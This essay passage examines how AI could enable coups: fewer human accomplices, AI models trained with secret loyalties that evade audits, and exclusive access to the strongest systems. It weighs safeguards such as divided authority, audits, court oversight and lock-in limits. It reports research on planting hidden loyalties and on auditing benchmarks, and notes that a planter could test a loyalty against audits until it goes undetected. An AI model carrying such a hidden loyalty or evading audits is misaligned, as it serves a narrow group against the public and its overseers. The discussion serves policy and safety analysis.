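In December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent soldiers to parliament. Within about three hours, 190 lawmakers had entered the building and voted to end it. The Constitutional Court later credited the citizens who resisted and the soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly, whereas machines that fully obeyed those orders might have kept the lawmakers out.

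As a rough calculation, suppose each person in a plot has an independent 5 percent chance of refusing to take part or exposing it. The chance that nobody does so is 0.6 percent for a plot that needs 100 people. If AI did enough of the work that the plot needed only ten people, the chance would rise to 60 percent.

The second reason is hidden loyalties, which Forethought feared in a single Western project. The armed forces could buy AI systems from a company without knowing that the systems were loyal to its chief executive. A model with a hidden loyalty might also pass it on to any successors it helped build.

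Researchers have already built simple versions of AIs with secret loyalties. According to *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (2026), developers can train these loyalties into open-weight models, and auditors who can only question the model fail to find them. The paper also mentions a frontier model, already in public use, that regularly consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. Neither example comes close to a coup, but they suggest that secret loyalties are already easier to plant than to detect.

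The third reason is exclusive access to the strongest systems. A group that had them months before anyone else could use them to plan a coup, hack military networks or design weapons, while its opponents had only weaker AI to respond with. AI companies already have a small version of this advantage over their customers.

### Company heads, heads of government and a multinational body

The head of an AI company would have the best opportunity to build a hidden loyalty into its models and would get the newest models first. But companies don't have armies, and a government that discovered a plot could arrest the plotters and cut off their electricity. So a chief executive would need to keep the plan secret or gain influence over the government first. Amodei warns that companies have sometimes captured states or come to act like them, as the East India Company did. He thinks AI companies need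 more separation of power than most businesses, and cites Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission.

A head of government commands soldiers, police and spies, and can give many orders openly. A president could ask for AI systems that obey the chain of command and then fill the chain with supporters, rather than have a secret loyalty built into the systems. In *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, imagines a "Country of IRS agents in a datacenter" going after a government's political opponents. Unlike human tax officials, these AI agents would not resign or tell a journalist.

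For now, heads of government look more dangerous than company heads, since they already control most of the force a coup would need and can put legal pressure on companies, as the US government did with Anthropic. Company heads could become the greater danger if governments came to depend on AI that only its makers understood. A president and a chief executive working together would be more dangerous than either alone, because the president could supply the force and legal power and the chief executive could supply the AI.

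A coup in a multinational body would need either accomplices in several governments or one member strong enough to overpower the rest. The country most likely to steal the weights is probably the one that hosts most of the computers, so Forethought's design would spread the computers out and split the encrypted weights. But if a small group did take over a body that held the only superintelligence, there might be no rival able to resist it.

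### Safeguards, secrecy and speed

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want to divide authority over powerful AI. For example, armed forces could buy systems from several developers and let no single official command most of them. The division has to include the people at the top. The American system for launching land-based nuclear missiles doesn't do this, because at least two officers must act together to launch one but the president alone can order the launch.

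Each extra person who has to agree adds delay and another possible leak. A committee can't debate every shot when a missile is four minutes away, but it could approve the rules for missile defence in advance and require several signatures to change them.

Developers can also publish rules against their models helping anyone seize power, and Anthropic's constitution for Claude has a section on this. Barak supports the aim but thinks that relying on a model's character to prevent a power grab is "doomed to fail". An AI on a closed military network can't check the news or consult people outside the network, so it may not detect that its task is part of a coup. Armed forces will also want models that refuse less often. Barak also would not want an AI to leak secrets on its own initiative, as Edward Snowden did.

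That last objection is weaker against a model that simply declines an obviously illegal order. Secrecy is a bigger problem. The public can read the rules for a commercial model, but a government may not want to reveal what a military version will refuse to do, because an enemy could exploit it. Citizens would then have to trust that the secret version still had the rule against coups.

Audits could look for hidden loyalties. To measure how well audits work, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built AuditBench, a set of 56 models with hidden behaviours that direct questioning doesn't reveal. The 14 kinds of behaviour include secret geopolitical loyalties. Because the researchers know what they planted, they can count how often an auditor finds it. However, someone planting a real secret loyalty could keep testing it against the best available audits until they failed to detect it.

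If auditors can't learn enough by questioning a model, they need to see its weights and training data, which are among a company's most valuable secrets. Thorough audits also take time, and a clean result would apply only to the version examined, so a company that releases a new model every few weeks would need an audit for each one.

It also matters who audits the models. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, points out that the executive branch has every reason to check them for loyalties to a company or a foreign state, but no such reason to check for loyalties to itself. Yet every institution now able to evaluate frontier models is part of that branch. Congress could set up its own auditors, but they would need security clearances and access that the executive might try to withhold.

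Legislatures and courts could also directly control some uses of AI. Amodei suggests that autonomous weapons should respond to court orders and legislation as well as to commanders, and that judges or a legal panel might hold an off switch. He would ban fully autonomous weapons inside the United States. He also wants anyone facing government action, such as a prosecution, to have AI at least as capable as the AI the government uses against them.

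Courts are slow compared with AI progress. At the pace METR reported in November, the length of task that AI can complete would grow about three and a half times during a dispute as long as the one between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Barak proposes giving courts, legislators, journalists and ordinary citizens strong AI of their own. An AI monitor could safely have more access to a classified programme than a human inspector, because its operators could erase its memory after it had read every document. The monitor should come from a different developer than the systems it watches, or both might have the same hidden loyalty.

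Spreading access this way makes it harder to keep dangerous models from criminals and foreign spies. Barak describes this as a trade-off between control and distribution, and favours narrow restrictions aimed at measurable risks. One compromise would give courts, opposition lawmakers and independent auditors access to the strongest models before the general public. This would reduce the danger of exclusive access without publishing the weights.

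### Lock-in and who gets the benefits

Lock-in happens when an early decision becomes too hard for later generations to reverse. Dictatorships have usually had some chance to change when the dictator died or lost the army's support. Spain held free elections within two years of Francisco Franco's death in 1975. An AI security force would never grow old or change sides, so it could keep enforcing a ruler's instructions after the ruler died. Even a well-meaning group could lock in a mistake by giving a superintelligence the group's values and making them impossible to change.

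Wealth could become locked in too. Amodei fears an economy stuck with very fast growth and very high inequality. Barak thinks a democracy would not tolerate this for long, because suffering voters would force the government to respond. If so, protecting democracy matters more than any particular plan for sharing wealth, since people who keep their political power can demand a better plan later.

Amodei proposes a basic income if AI permanently reduces the demand for workers, paid for by taxes on the relevant companies or on capital gains. He also suggests universal capital accounts, which would give everyone some investments. Investments that people own may be harder to take away than a yearly payment. For example, Alaska pays residents a dividend from its oil fund, but in 2016 the governor cut it by about half, and the state's supreme court let the cut stand.

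These plans mostly help people in countries that can tax AI companies. Amodei's coalition would also try to bring the benefits to developing countries. In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a windfall clause, in which companies would promise now to give away part of any profits above a very high threshold, such as 1 percent of world economic output. The promise costs little while nobody knows which company will win, but a company rich enough to owe the money might be powerful enough to avoid paying.

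Hastings-Woodhouse wants a national AGI project to plan from the start for what happens after it succeeds. It would need a way to use its advantage without violence, without taking away its adversaries' sovereignty and without provoking retaliation. She thinks this may be impossible, in which case the project should turn to diplomacy. The plan should also keep early decisions reversible where possible. For example, new powers could expire unless a legislature renewed them, and governments could keep enough trained people to take over from AI. The handover in Plan A, which gives AIs the final say over launching nuclear weapons, would be much harder to undo.

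Some commitments, however, are useful only if they are hard to reverse. Aschenbrenner would offer China a promise of non-interference, but it would be worth little if the next president could cancel it. Limits on power also need to be hard to reverse, because whoever takes over will want to remove them. It would make sense for emergency powers over AI to lapse every year unless Congress renewed them, and for the repeal of a ban on using autonomous weapons against citizens to require a large majority.
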